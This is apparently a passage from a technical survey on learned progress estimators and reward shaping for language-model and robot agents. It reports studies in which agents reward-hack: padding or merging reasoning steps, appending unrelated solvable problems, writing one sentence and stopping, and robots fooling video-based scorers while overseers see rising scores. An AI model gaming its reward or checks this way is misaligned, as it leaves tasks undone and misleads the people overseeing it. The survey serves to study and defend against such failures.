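The program stays the same throughout training, reads only the current state and uses the correct discount. The formula treats the last step like any other, so a failed run keeps some credit. But in the experiments with a discount of 0.99 and runs of 500 steps, the final potential shrinks to less than 1% of its size when discounted back to the start of the run.

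PRM4RL reached nearly 100% success on two difficult tasks, lifting a peg upright and picking an object out of a hole, while competing methods stayed below 15%. In an ablation, which removes one component to measure its effect, the developers rewarded the robot with Φ itself at every step. Its success rate rose at first and then fell, while its total reward kept growing. This resembles the third scheme in the puzzle, where the agent gets more reward by staying in a half-finished state than by completing the task.

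The method relies on a program that can read the exact positions of objects, which a simulator provides. For a web page or a camera image, developers usually have to learn the potential from data.

### MiRA: milestones for web agents

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, train such a potential for agents that operate websites. They found that agents often got stuck partway and repeated the same actions, including in nearly half of the runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model. Their training method, MiRA, rewards agents for approaching intermediate milestones.

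Gemini 2.5 Pro first divides each task into a fixed number of milestones, such as four. If the task is to report an invoice's total, the milestones are opening the invoice section, searching for the invoice, opening its details and identifying the total. The developers compared milestone completion with real outcomes. In pairs of one successful and one failed run, the successful run had completed a larger share of its milestones about 84% of the time. But 21% of the runs that completed every milestone still failed, and 40% of the successful runs missed at least one.

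A checker, also based on Gemini, records when the agent completes each milestone. The developers then fill in the steps between them. If a task has K milestones and the agent reaches milestone j at step t_j, the progress label for a step t before the next milestone is

p_t = [j + (t − t_j)/(t_(j+1) − t_j)] / K.

Suppose an agent completes the first two of three milestones at steps 2 and 4, and the run ends at step 9. Step 1 gets a label of 0.17 and step 3 gets 0.5. After the second milestone, the labels rise evenly to 1 at the end of the run, even if the agent completes the third milestone at step 6, so step 7 gets 0.87. This rewards the agent for the final checks and for ending the run. Between milestones, however, the labels simply rise with the step count, so they have the same weakness as other time-based labels.

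The *potential critic* P is a network that learns to predict these labels from the task, the current page and the agent's previous actions. The developers first trained it on runs from 1,237 tasks and kept updating it while the agent learned. They took the shaping signal only from runs that eventually succeeded. The agent's reward at each step is

r + α[P(s′) − P(s)],

where r is 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise. The weight α is 0.3. A second network, the *value critic* V, learns only from final outcomes and predicts the chance of success.

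MiRA averages two estimates of an action's advantage to decide how much to encourage it. One uses the next shaped reward and the change in V, and the other uses all later shaped rewards in the run. Training has six phases, and after each one the developers choose new tasks that resemble those the agent failed.

The tests used WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including shops, a discussion forum and a map service. The agent was Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters.

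| Version of Gemma 3 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6.4% |
| After imitating demonstrations | 30.9% |
| MiRA without the potential critic | about 35% |
| Full MiRA | 43.0% |

About two-thirds of the rise from 6.4% to 43.0% therefore came from imitating demonstrations, and the learned progress reward added about 8 percentage points. The share of runs that got stuck partway fell from about 33% after imitation to 21% after full training, while the share in which the agent stopped with a wrong answer rose to about 31%. The developers see this shift as an advance because agents now reach the end of the task. They also note that the model judging success during training often checked whether the agent had reached the right page but missed errors in the answer.

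### Where MiRA leaves the theorem

The MiRA paper acknowledges that its method does not meet the strict conditions for potential-based shaping. It argues that the progress reward still does not bias the agent away from success, because the value critic learns only from outcomes, but the paper's formulas don't support this argument.

First, the shaping term leaves out the discount, although MiRA trains with γ = 0.9. Over a run, this adds a reward of α(1 − γ)P for each intermediate state, discounted for delay, so the agent gets a small reward for the level of its score as well as for improvements. In the block puzzle, if the bad tower has a progress score of one half, putting B on C and taking it off again would earn 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.45) = 0.015. Correct shaping would remove this weak incentive to loop.

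Second, a failed run keeps its final potential. If an action raises the score from 0 to 0.5, the agent immediately earns 0.15, while a success 20 steps later has a discounted value of only 0.12. Correct shaping would later subtract the early gain.

Third, the value critic does not remove the bias. With correct shaping, the value of a state becomes V − Φ, so the shaping terms cancel when the algorithm calculates an action's advantage. MiRA adds the progress reward but uses V without subtracting the potential Φ. Suppose an action lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points and raises the progress score by 0.5, which earns a progress reward of 0.15. Ignoring the discount, its one-step advantage is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so this estimate encourages a harmful action.

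In a separate test, the weight strongly affected success, which was 30.9% with α = 0, 36.4% with 0.3, 28.5% with 0.5 and 25.5% with 0.8. The developers conclude that a large weight makes the agent pursue milestones at the expense of the task. The theorem alone is not enough to confirm this explanation, because a larger potential can also slow learning without changing the best policy. Either way, MiRA's benefit depends on keeping the progress reward small, and the developers suggest phasing it out during training.

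### Progressive point matching: credit for failed attempts

Fu and colleagues keep partial credit for failed attempts on purpose. Their method, progressive point matching, starts from a reference solution and identifies n intermediate results, including the final answer. Let φ(s) be the number of these results that the agent has reached. Each segment of its work earns the increase

φ(s′) − φ(s).

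An agent may reach the answer by a different route and miss some of the intermediate results, so the method gives full credit for any result that a later one has made unnecessary. Reaching the final answer earns all n points. The paper calls the reward unbiased and proves that it has the same optimal policies as a reward for success alone, provided that some policy reaches the answer with probability 1. The payments add up to the value of φ at the end of the run, which equals n only if the agent has reached the answer. A policy therefore earns the maximum of n on average if and only if it always succeeds.

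The condition about certain success matters because, without it, progressive point matching can reward an agent more for never finishing the task. Suppose a task has 10 points and the agent can follow only two strategies. One always earns 9 points but never finishes. The other finishes half the time, earning all 10 points, and earns 2 points when it fails. The first strategy earns more under progressive point matching, with an average of 9 points against 6, but the second earns more under a reward for success. The second would also earn more under correct shaping, which would take back the points from failed runs.

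The method also assumes that the agent never loses progress. This suits mathematical proofs, where a lemma remains true after a bad next step, but it suits physical and software tasks less well. For example, if glue makes the tower B on C on A a dead end, an agent that builds it would keep its credit for putting B on C, even though it can no longer finish.

Despite these risks, rewarding estimated progress lets the agent learn even when all its attempts fail. The developers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on artificial mathematics problems of increasing length, and another language model checked which intermediate results it had reached. On the shortest problems, rewarding only the outcome worked slightly better than progressive point matching, with success rates of 68% and 65%. Progressive point matching reached 42% on problems twice as long and 19% on problems three times as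 long, compared with 8% and 9% for the outcome reward. A reward for logically consistent steps did no better than the outcome reward on the longer problems.

Results on competition mathematics were mixed. The method scored lower than ordinary GRPO on problems from the 2025 AIME (53.5% against 56.0%) but higher on problems from HMMT (37.9% against 35.4%).

The length limit also changed what the agent learned. On a set of very hard problems, an agent trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens (pieces of text) outperformed one trained with 8,000 when both had 16,000 in the test. The second agent had learned to guess early and stop. The developers suggest that very short limits make the answer unreachable, so the agent learns to maximise partial progress, while intermediate limits push it to guess. Their proof applies only when the limit is long enough for the agent to finish reliably. Partial credit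 is most useful when an agent rarely succeeds, but that is also when it can change which policy is best.

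## Why wrong states can look close to success

Wrong states can look close to success for several reasons. The tower B on C on A gets its misleading score because the estimator counts goal relations. Estimators also overrate wrong states when they score by appearance, lack the task's history, have no dead ends in their training data, or underestimate a hard last step. The remedy depends on the cause, so adding failed runs to the training data can help an estimator recognise dead ends, but it doesn't help one whose input omits the task's history.

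### Subgoals that have to be undone

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a function and replace the library that the function uses. If it fixes the function first, a checklist shows the task as half done. The new library then breaks the fix, and the agent has to write it again. An agent that replaces the library first also gets 50%, but it won't have to redo that work.

Wilt and Ruml (2015), in *Building a Heuristic for Greedy Search*, measured how much extra search such subgoals can cause in the Towers of Hanoi. In their four-peg version, the player moves 12 disks of different sizes to a target peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The heuristic estimates the distance to the goal by adding the exact distance for the eight largest disks on their own to that for the four smallest. This sum is closer to the true distance than the large-disk distance alone, and A\*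 expanded 2.2 million states with it, compared with 4.6 million without the small disks. But greedy search, which always explores the state with the lowest estimate, expanded 36,023 states with the sum and 771 without the small disks.

In the Tower of Hanoi, putting the small disks on the target peg lowers a distance estimate that sums over all the disks, but the small disks may have to leave again before a larger disk can move there. If the estimate ignores the small disks, moving them out of the way doesn't raise it, so the search can reach the goal without the estimate ever rising.

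An estimate that leaves out parts of the state can reach zero while those parts are still wrong. Wilt and Ruml show this with a sliding puzzle of 11 tiles and heuristics that track six of them. If the six form an L along two edges, the search can arrange the other five without disturbing them, and greedy search needed 258 expansions on average. If the six form a checkerboard pattern, the search usually has to move some of them again, and greedy search needed 11,583. A\* needed about 1.3 and 1.4 million expansions, respectively. For an agent's checklist, this suggests choosing subgoals that the agent can leave in place while it finishes the rest of the task.

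### Appearance in place of completion

A robot that has to find a laptop can get a high progress score for an object that only looks like one. Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared three vision-language models on a recorded search for an out-of-sight laptop in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*. The recording came from a planner that heads for its target, so progress should have risen steadily. One model, Qwen, gave a near-maximum score too early, mostly because it recognised a laptop that wasn't there.

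One mistake of this kind can spoil the feedback for a whole run if the reward depends on the highest score so far. In an example from the paper, the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The agent gets credit for reaching 0.9, then nothing for real progress until the score passes 0.9. Yong and colleagues remove such peaks by comparing each score with the median of its neighbours. The filter needs later scores as well as earlier ones, so a live monitor could use it only with a delay. It also wouldn't remove a mistake that lasted for many frames.

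Failed work can resemble good work for most of a run. In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a successful and a failed attempt at folding cloth, giving each attempt one point whenever its estimated progress reached a new high. With four existing models, the failed attempt earned between 82% and 97% as many points as the successful one. Their own model, RARM, matches each short clip to a moment in one successful demonstration and ignores weak matches. It gave the failed attempt 50% as many points as the successful one, but 189% as many when weak matches also counted. The comparison covers only one pair of recordings, and the points count new highs without measuring how high the estimated progress went.

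*ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 15 altered examples to test whether progress models check a video against its instruction. Some videos stopped early, so every action in them was correct but the task was unfinished. On a scale of 0 to 100, TOPReward's scores for these videos were off by 50 points on average and Robometer's by 33. In other examples, the instruction came from an unrelated task, so the right score was always zero. Three models were off by 25 to 49 points, so an overseer relying on them would have seen progress on a task the robot wasn't attempting.

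### Reasoning that looks better without being better

Written work can also look more convincing than it is. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models for mathematics by changing the form of a solution while keeping its answer. They had a language model write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems and insert a plausible error into half of them. After they discarded unusable cases, 4,687 solutions remained.

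They altered these chains by adding steps that only restate or re-check earlier ones, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and inserting phrases such as "clearly". A score that measures correctness should stay the same after each change. The table shows how far each model's scores correlated with correct answers, how much that correlation fell, and how many chains gained more than 10% in score.

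| Model | Original correlation | Fall after adding steps | Fall after reordering | Scores up over 10% after adding steps | Scores up over 10% after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
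| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Math-Shepherd and Skywork were most sensitive to the order of the steps, while Qwen and DeepSeek were most sensitive to the number of steps. RLHFlow looks stable, but its scores had little connection with correctness to begin with. Confident phrases hardly changed how well any model's scores correlated with correctness. Most worryingly, reordering the steps raised Math-Shepherd's scores for wrong solutions towards those for right ones.

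Simple arithmetic explains how extra steps can raise a score. Suppose a model scores a chain by averaging its k steps, and the average is r. Adding m steps with an average of r′ changes the score by

[m / (k + m)] × (r′ − r).

If four steps have an average score of 0.6 and an agent adds two restatements that score 0.9 each, the average rises to 0.7. The agent can therefore raise its average by repeating whatever the model tends to score highly, although restatements that score below the average will lower it.

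The percentages in the last two columns somewhat overstate the problem, because a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.6. Reordering also damaged the reasoning in 11% of the altered chains that people checked. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid chains they found, but the annotators examined only 500, so some of the remaining score changes may have been justified. The evidence for the effect of adding steps is stronger, since only 3.6% of those chains were invalid. The researchers also tried to detect altered chains by looking for unusual scores, but they caught almost none because the scores stayed within the normal range.

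### Missing history

Many estimators receive only the latest image, or receive the history but use it poorly. In one task that Zhang and colleagues studied, a robot must carry each of several red blocks to a green mat and back to its original place, working from left to right. A single image doesn't show where the block in the gripper came from or how many round trips the robot has completed.

More training cannot solve this for an estimator that uses only the current image. If two moments look identical but one is 25% of the way through the task and the other 75%, the estimator must give both the same score, so its average error on the pair is at least 25 points. In another task, a robot presses the same button eight times, so true progress after each press is 12.5%, 25% and so on up to 100%. The best single score for eight identical images is also wrong by 25 points on average.

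Models that took earlier images as input made these mistakes too. One gave almost the same score after every button press. Another rated a task 78% complete when the robot had put only one of three tubes into a rack, because the image didn't show that this was the first step in the sequence.

To measure how much the missing information mattered, Zhang and colleagues collected 120 videos of 24 tasks and marked 552 steps by hand. They tested five progress models on every step, once with the instruction for the whole task and once with an instruction for the current step that included the missing facts, such as where the block belonged. The models' average errors ranged from 15.6 to 31.0 points with the whole-task instruction and from 3.4 to 6.7 points with the step instruction. Each model's error fell by 77–82%, and the extra information helped on 93% of the steps.

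Most of this improvement comes from knowing which step is under way rather than from the models' own judgement. The researchers marked where every step began and ended and placed each model's score at that step's true position in the task. The videos average 4.6 steps, so each step covers about 22 points. If progress were even within each step, an estimator that always output "halfway through this step" would be off by only five or six points on average. When each step instead started from the score the model had reached at the end of the previous one, the error fell by only 7% for one model and 30% for another, and by 55–70% for the other three.

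ProgressCompass finds the current step without human help. A general vision-language model describes the step and what the scene should look like afterwards, a second one checks whether the scene now looks that way, and Robometer scores the progress within the step. This reduced Robometer's error from 25.4 to 9.3 points without changing Robometer itself. When the checking model didn't receive the description of the expected scene, the error was 17.5 points, and the system got stuck on an unconfirmed step in 40 videos instead of 7.

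### Dead ends that successful runs never contain

Suppose an agent has to move customer records to a new database. In every recording of a successful run, the agent deletes the old database near the end, after checking the copy. An estimator trained on these recordings can learn to treat the absence of the old database as a sign that the task is almost done. If an agent deletes the old database when half the records haven't been copied, the score goes up even though the deletion has made success impossible.

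Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event2Reward* why editing successful recordings doesn't fill this gap. A reversed video can show a robot putting a cup back on the table but can't show the cup slipping from the gripper, because the original contains no such image. Labelling a whole run as a failure brings in real failures but doesn't identify when things went wrong. A failed run may have gone well until its last few seconds, and a successful one may include a drop and a recovery.

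Event2Reward therefore learns from comparisons within real runs. If a cup falls back onto the table, annotators don't have to decide whether the task is now 30% or 40% complete. They record only that progress is lower than it was just before the drop and, if the robot recovers, lower than it is afterwards. For a score p during the setback, the training penalty is

[p − min(p_before, p_after) + m]²,

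or zero if the amount in brackets is negative. Here m is the smallest gap the developers will accept. If the score was 0.6 before the drop and 0.7 after the recovery, and m is 0.1, any score above 0.5 during the setback incurs a penalty. A language model and human annotators labelled the recordings independently, and in one set of 8,146 they agreed on the main type of event 88% of the time.

When the robot never recovers, the method requires only that the score fall. If the robot breaks a cup, the score could therefore drop only from 0.6 to 0.5. An overseer can see from the drop that something went wrong, but not that the task has become impossible.

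### The hard last step

A robot that holds a plug one millimetre from its socket appears to have almost finished, and the camera image may barely change when the plug goes in. Yet robots often fail at this point. After 30 minutes of training with Event2Reward, real robots succeeded 60% of the time on three precise insertion tasks and 90% on three other object-handling tasks. The comparison is imperfect because Nie and colleagues used a different training method for each group, and only the second group began with a capable pretrained policy.

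Percentage complete can be an especially misleading measure of how close an agent is to success. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an agent completes each of the first nine with a probability of 99% and the last with a probability of 30%. After nine steps the task is 90% complete, but the chance of success has only risen from 27% to 30%. Similarly, some runs by MiRA's web agents reached every milestone and still failed.

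An estimate of one remaining step would be correct in this example, but wrong if the last step involved work that the estimate doesn't include, such as the dozens of small corrections a robot may need to line up a plug.

### Necessary detours that look like setbacks

Estimators also make the opposite error, giving a low score to a state on the best route. When the robot in the red-block task carries a block back from the green mat, it seems to be undoing the first half of its work. In a recording that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the model's score fell at each return, although the instruction called for every one. The same problem arises when a web agent has to leave its target page to log in.

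A technique from planning has a similar side effect. For a particular sliding puzzle, programmers can build a heuristic that tracks the tiles furthest from their places. This raises the estimates near the start, including those for states that the solution must pass through. In Wilt and Ruml's experiments, A\* needed about 480,000 expansions with this heuristic, compared with 1.25 million with one that tracks an L-shaped group of tiles. Greedy search puts off states with high estimates, so the same change raised its expansions from 258 to 8,530.

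The same heuristic can produce both errors. In the Towers of Hanoi, the combined estimate is too favourable when the small disks reach the target peg too early. It also makes greedy search delay exploring states where the large disks are well placed but the small ones are not.

An image alone is often not enough to tell a detour from a setback, because putting a block back can be a mistake in one task and the goal of another. Nie and colleagues therefore had annotators judge each event against the instruction. They counted a missed grasp as lost progress only if the robot had already been holding the object.

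### How to test the order of states

Since these errors make worse states look better than good ones, developers can test an estimator by comparing its ordering of states with the true one. A common measure is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

It is 1 if every pair is in the right order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and around 0 if the ordering is random.

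In the three-block puzzle, τ depends heavily on which states are tested. Across four states (the start, the bad tower, the three loose blocks, and B on C with A on the table), the count of unmet goal relations orders two of the six pairs correctly, orders two wrongly and ties on two, so τ is 0. Adding the finished tower, which the count rates correctly, raises τ to 0.4. If the test uses only the states in the shortest solution, τ is 0.83 and no pair is in the wrong order, because the bad tower never appears. A developer who tested the count on expert demonstrations would therefore not see that it misjudges the bad tower.

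In *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search*, Wilt and Ruml examined several explanations for why some heuristics help greedy search, and found that a heuristic's rank correlation with the true distance was a good predictor of how well it works. In an earlier paper, they used this correlation to choose automatically which six tiles of the sliding puzzle to track. Greedy search then needed 427 expansions, compared with an average of 17,641 over all choices of six tiles and 193,849 for the worst choice.

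For language-model agents, *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the true distances with the action values, Q(s, a), of a strong reference policy. A scoring method does well if it ranks actions in the same order as these values. The test can therefore compare the options an agent has to choose between, whereas a test on a single recorded run only compares earlier moments with later ones.

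The usual alternative is to train an agent with each scoring method and see how well the agent performs. This is expensive, and a good result may come from some other detail of the training. QVal requires no training, which made it possible to compare 21 methods from seven families in four environments, using six open language models and more than 1,200 experiments. Simple prompts consistently did better than recent specialised methods, and methods from the same family performed similarly. *SignalBench*, which appears to describe the same experiments under another name, reports that these findings also held for different types of value estimate.

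The prompted model ordered actions better than its competitors did, but that doesn't show it is accurate enough to train an agent. A method also gets credit for sharing the reference policy's weaknesses. For example, if that policy usually gets lost after a necessary detour, a method gets credit for giving the detour a low value.

In *VLD*, Milikic, Patel and Frey (2025) tested a model of the same name that predicts how many steps separate a camera-guided robot from a goal described by an image or text. For their *ordinal consistency* test, they used the last image of each recorded route as the goal and calculated τ between the predicted distances and the true number of steps left. In one set of simulated homes, τ was 0.82 over the last 20 steps and 0.61 over the last 100. Without ties, this means that about 91% and 80% of the pairs were in the right order. When they left out the last 20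 steps, where the goal was most likely to be in view, τ fell to 0.35, with about two-thirds of the pairs in the right order.

The score depended heavily on the training data. A version trained only on real videos scored about 0.1 on the simulated routes because it predicted nearly the same distance everywhere. Milikic and colleagues attribute this to walking videos in which people turn, pause and explore. In such videos, the number of steps between two moments is a poor guide to the distance between the two places.

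The estimators' ranking by ordinal consistency also matched their ranking by usefulness. The developers trained a navigation policy in simulation on true distances with realistic errors added, then replaced those distances with the estimators' predictions. The policy succeeded 73.1% of the time with VLD, compared with 60.5% and 27.9% with two models that had scored lower on ordinal consistency. A policy trained and tested with exact distances succeeded 95.8% of the time. A policy trained on VLD's predictions from the start succeeded only 56.6% of the time and needed much more training.

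Like the shortest solution in the block puzzle, the routes in the test get steadily closer to their goals. The test therefore doesn't check whether the predicted distance rises when a robot turns back or enters a room with no other exit, and an estimator could score perfectly while missing every such setback.

### Errors that an optimiser will find

Even a test that includes setbacks can hide a dangerous error, because it averages over many states. If an estimator orders 1,000 states perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are in the wrong order, and Kendall's τ is still 0.996. But an agent that seeks the highest score would aim for the worst state.

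If a progress estimator wrongly scores one state in 1,000 as close to success, a test on 500 randomly chosen states has a 61% chance of missing every such state. An agent that encounters 5,000 states at the same error rate has a 99% chance of reaching at least one. If the agent gets a high reward there, training makes it return, so an error that was rare in the test can become common in the agent's behaviour.

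Agreement with a reference policy has the same limitation. Developers could calculate the reference policy's values in strange states, but they would first have to know which ones to include. The altered chains in EST-PRM go further than ordinary test data because they change features that an agent could learn to exploit. But Shihab and colleagues chose the alterations in advance, and they acknowledge that an attacker who adapted to the scores might find other weaknesses. Reinforcement learning also adapts to the scores, even when no one intends an attack. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports experiments in which agents rewarded for predicting their next observation learned to predict it almost perfectly while their success rate fell to zero.

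## What happens when agents are optimised against the estimate

Picking the highest-scoring of several options is enough to make an estimator's errors matter, even if nobody trains an agent on the scores, because the highest score is more likely than the others to be too high.

### Selection on error

Suppose N options are equally good, and the estimator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The option with the largest error then gets the highest score. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives that option's average overestimate as σm_N, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m_N is about 0.56 for two options, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. If every option has a 50% chance of success and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest-scoring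 of 16 options will score about 68% on average.

When the options differ in quality, part of the top-scoring option's lead is real. Suppose scores and true quality are both normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of their variance reflects true quality. On average, the top-scoring option of 16 will then score about 35 points above the mean but be only about 18 points better.

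The same effect can make a harmful change look like an improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies AI systems that test changes to themselves and keep those that score well. Suppose a change lowers the success rate by 5 points and the test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The change will appear to help in 16% of tests. In those tests the error averages 7.6 points, so the 5-point loss looks like a gain of 2.6 points on average.

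With normal errors, comparing more options helps less than the scores suggest, but it doesn't make the chosen option worse on average. Falsely close states can make it worse. Suppose 20% of options lead to success, 79% are failures with low scores, and 1% are falsely close and outscore everything else.

| Options compared | Winner leads to success | Winner is falsely close |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
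| 4 | 57% | 4% |
| 16 | 83% | 15% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |

The chance of success peaks at about 14 options and then falls, although the chosen option's average score keeps rising. This is *over-optimisation*, which means pushing for a higher score until real success levels off or falls. The promise-only model in WebShop may be an example, since its success rate fell when the search widened. The danger grows with task length because an agent may make such a choice at every turn.

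A test with few attempts can miss the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that when a checker accepts or rejects attempts, the success rate is the chance that it accepts any of them multiplied by the share of accepted attempts that are correct. Suppose 10% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. With four attempts, the success rate is 29%, close to the 31% for a checker that accepts the same share of correct attempts but no wrong ones. With 64 attempts, the first checker's success rate is 67% and the second's is more than 99%. More attempts cannot raise the first checker's rate above 67%, because one-third of the attempts it accepts are wrong.

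More data reduces random errors but may leave systematic ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with unlimited data from randomly assigned treatments. The model is again accurate on average, but the treatment it rates highest has no benefit. The benefit it predicts for that treatment is about as large as the true benefit of the best one.

### A rising score and a falling success rate

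Training an agent on an estimator's scores repeats this selection thousands of times and changes which states the agent reaches. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on household tasks in ALFWorld, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet within 30 actions. Choudhury's system shares the name AgentPRM with the one tested in WebShop, but they are different systems.

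Each round of training has three stages:

1. The agent attempts many tasks. A program labels each action in each situation with the average final result of the runs that included it.
2. An estimator learns to predict these labels.
3. The agent generates pairs of responses and learns to prefer the one with the higher score. A penalty discourages it from moving far from its policy at the start of the round.

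The next round starts with new attempts by the improved agent, so the estimator learns from the states that this agent reaches. Over three rounds, the success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and finally 88.1%. Choosing the best-scoring of 16 responses at every turn raised it to 91.0%.

Choudhury also trained an agent for too long against an estimator that had learned from 10,000 runs. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the estimator's score for it on validation tasks kept rising. An overseer who saw only the score would have concluded that the agent was still improving.

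Choudhury then tested whether several estimators, each trained on a different part of the data, would disagree once the agent began to exploit one of them. Disagreement would have provided a warning without requiring a measure of real success, but all the estimators' scores rose during training. Training on different data gives estimators different random errors, but estimators with the same design and the same kind of labels can still share systematic errors, which an ensemble can't reveal.

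The fall from 82% to 70% comes from one training curve for a small model, so the exact size of the drop means little. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found a similar pattern in an agent that edits videos, even though the agent's reward also included the real outcome. After 30 training updates, the reward for individual steps kept rising while the outcome reward fell. On all but one type of task, the agent ended up worse than one trained on outcomes alone, possibly because it overused the rewarded behaviours and ran out of permitted interactions before finishing.

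### Solutions that satisfy the scorer

Mathematics makes it easier to see what an agent has learned, because a program can check the final answer and people can read the solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition. The only reward was the score from a process reward model.

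The experiment used two such models. Skywork estimates the chance of success at each step, and the reward was its score for the last step. Qwen looks for the first error, and the reward was its lowest score for any step. The paper's summary gives final scores above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%. With Skywork, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

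The agent trained with Skywork wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out how much of the higher score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model rephrase the agent's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% depended on something other than wording, but it isn't evidence of better mathematics, since accuracy had hardly improved.

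A model can be insensitive to differences in style among ordinary solutions and still reward a style that an agent develops during training. In an earlier test in the same paper, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average. That test used a larger Skywork model, so the comparison is not exact.

The agent trained with Qwen found a simpler strategy. It wrote one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, then stopped. The sentence contained no mathematical error, so its lowest step score was high. A model that only checks for mistakes gives the agent no reason to attempt the problem. The paper also reports that short text sequences can be designed to raise the scores of faulty solutions, although this worked much better on the smaller Skywork model than on the others.

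The experiment shows that scores can rise almost to the maximum without any real progress. It does not show how much a better reward would have achieved, because these problems were very hard for such a small agent and there was no comparison with a reward for correct answers.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward using a stronger agent with 7 billion parameters. Its process reward models judge each step in writing and then give a verdict on the whole solution. The researchers tried several formulas for turning these judgements into a reward, and the agent exploited the details of each one.

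One formula was

0.4 × (steps judged correct / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict.

The agent learned to split simple arithmetic into many small steps. It used 19 steps on one problem early in training and 39 later. If two steps are wrong in each version, the longer solution's reward is only 0.02 higher. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so if every attempt in a group gets the same verdict, this difference can affect training as much as the difference between success and failure normally does.

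Another formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps. The agent then put its entire solution into a single step, which earned the full reward if the model judged it correct.

Using only the final verdict removed the incentive to change the number of steps, but the agent exploited another weakness. After failing to solve the given problem, it added an unrelated one that it could solve. The reward model gave full marks for the added problem, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. This happened within 50 to 100 training steps with two of the reward models. With a third, training went smoothly until it collapsed at step 400, so a long period of normal behaviour didn't show that the reward was safe.

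### Perceived and true success

Robots can satisfy a video-based estimator in similar ways. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to watch a robot, describe what has changed and score its progress from −100 to 100. They then used these scores as the only reward for robots that started with random movements and no demonstrations. The reward at each moment was the current score. They also tested potential-based shaping but found the current score sufficient.

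SOLE-R1 led to a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot. The strongest alternatives were two general models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini, which reached this level on seven and five tasks respectively. Most specialised robot reward models had almost no success outside one simulator.

For every task, Schroeder and colleagues compared *perceived success*, based on the highest progress score in each run, with true success. If both were low, the scores gave the robot too little guidance. If perceived success was high but true success was low, the robot had learned to raise the score without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Failures with SOLE-R1 were mostly of the first kind, while those with GPT-5 and Gemini were mostly reward hacking. The first kind is much safer for an overseer because the low score correctly shows that the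 robot has failed.

The researchers also reviewed 100 runs by hand and recorded the main error in each failure.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not determine an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Relied on a resemblance to success | 15% | 18% | 20% |

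A general model might score a gripper that hides an object as if the robot had lifted it. The robot can then earn a high reward by moving the gripper in front of the camera. The 100 runs were split among all the methods, so the percentages for any one model are imprecise, but the difference in false successes is large.

The training data affected how SOLE-R1 failed. The model had learned from expert demonstrations and simulated runs with random mistakes. When the developers left out the runs with mistakes and kept only expert videos and reversed clips, reward hacking became more common. Removing the written reasoning mostly made the scores flatter and noisier, so the robot had less to learn from.

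### When success and failure rise together

In the experiments so far, a developer who measured real success would have noticed the problem. But success can also rise while the agent learns a harmful behaviour. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced a robot reward model of the same name, reported an early sign of this in a competing model, RoboReward. In cluttered scenes, RoboReward often assigned the top score when the robot handled the wrong object. A robot trained on its scores often dropped a toy ear of corn into the dish rack instead of the pot.

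*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in Robometer and measured its effect. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The researchers trained copies of this robot with different rewards and tested each on 512 starting situations. The simulator recorded which drawer had opened, so the measurements didn't depend on the reward models.

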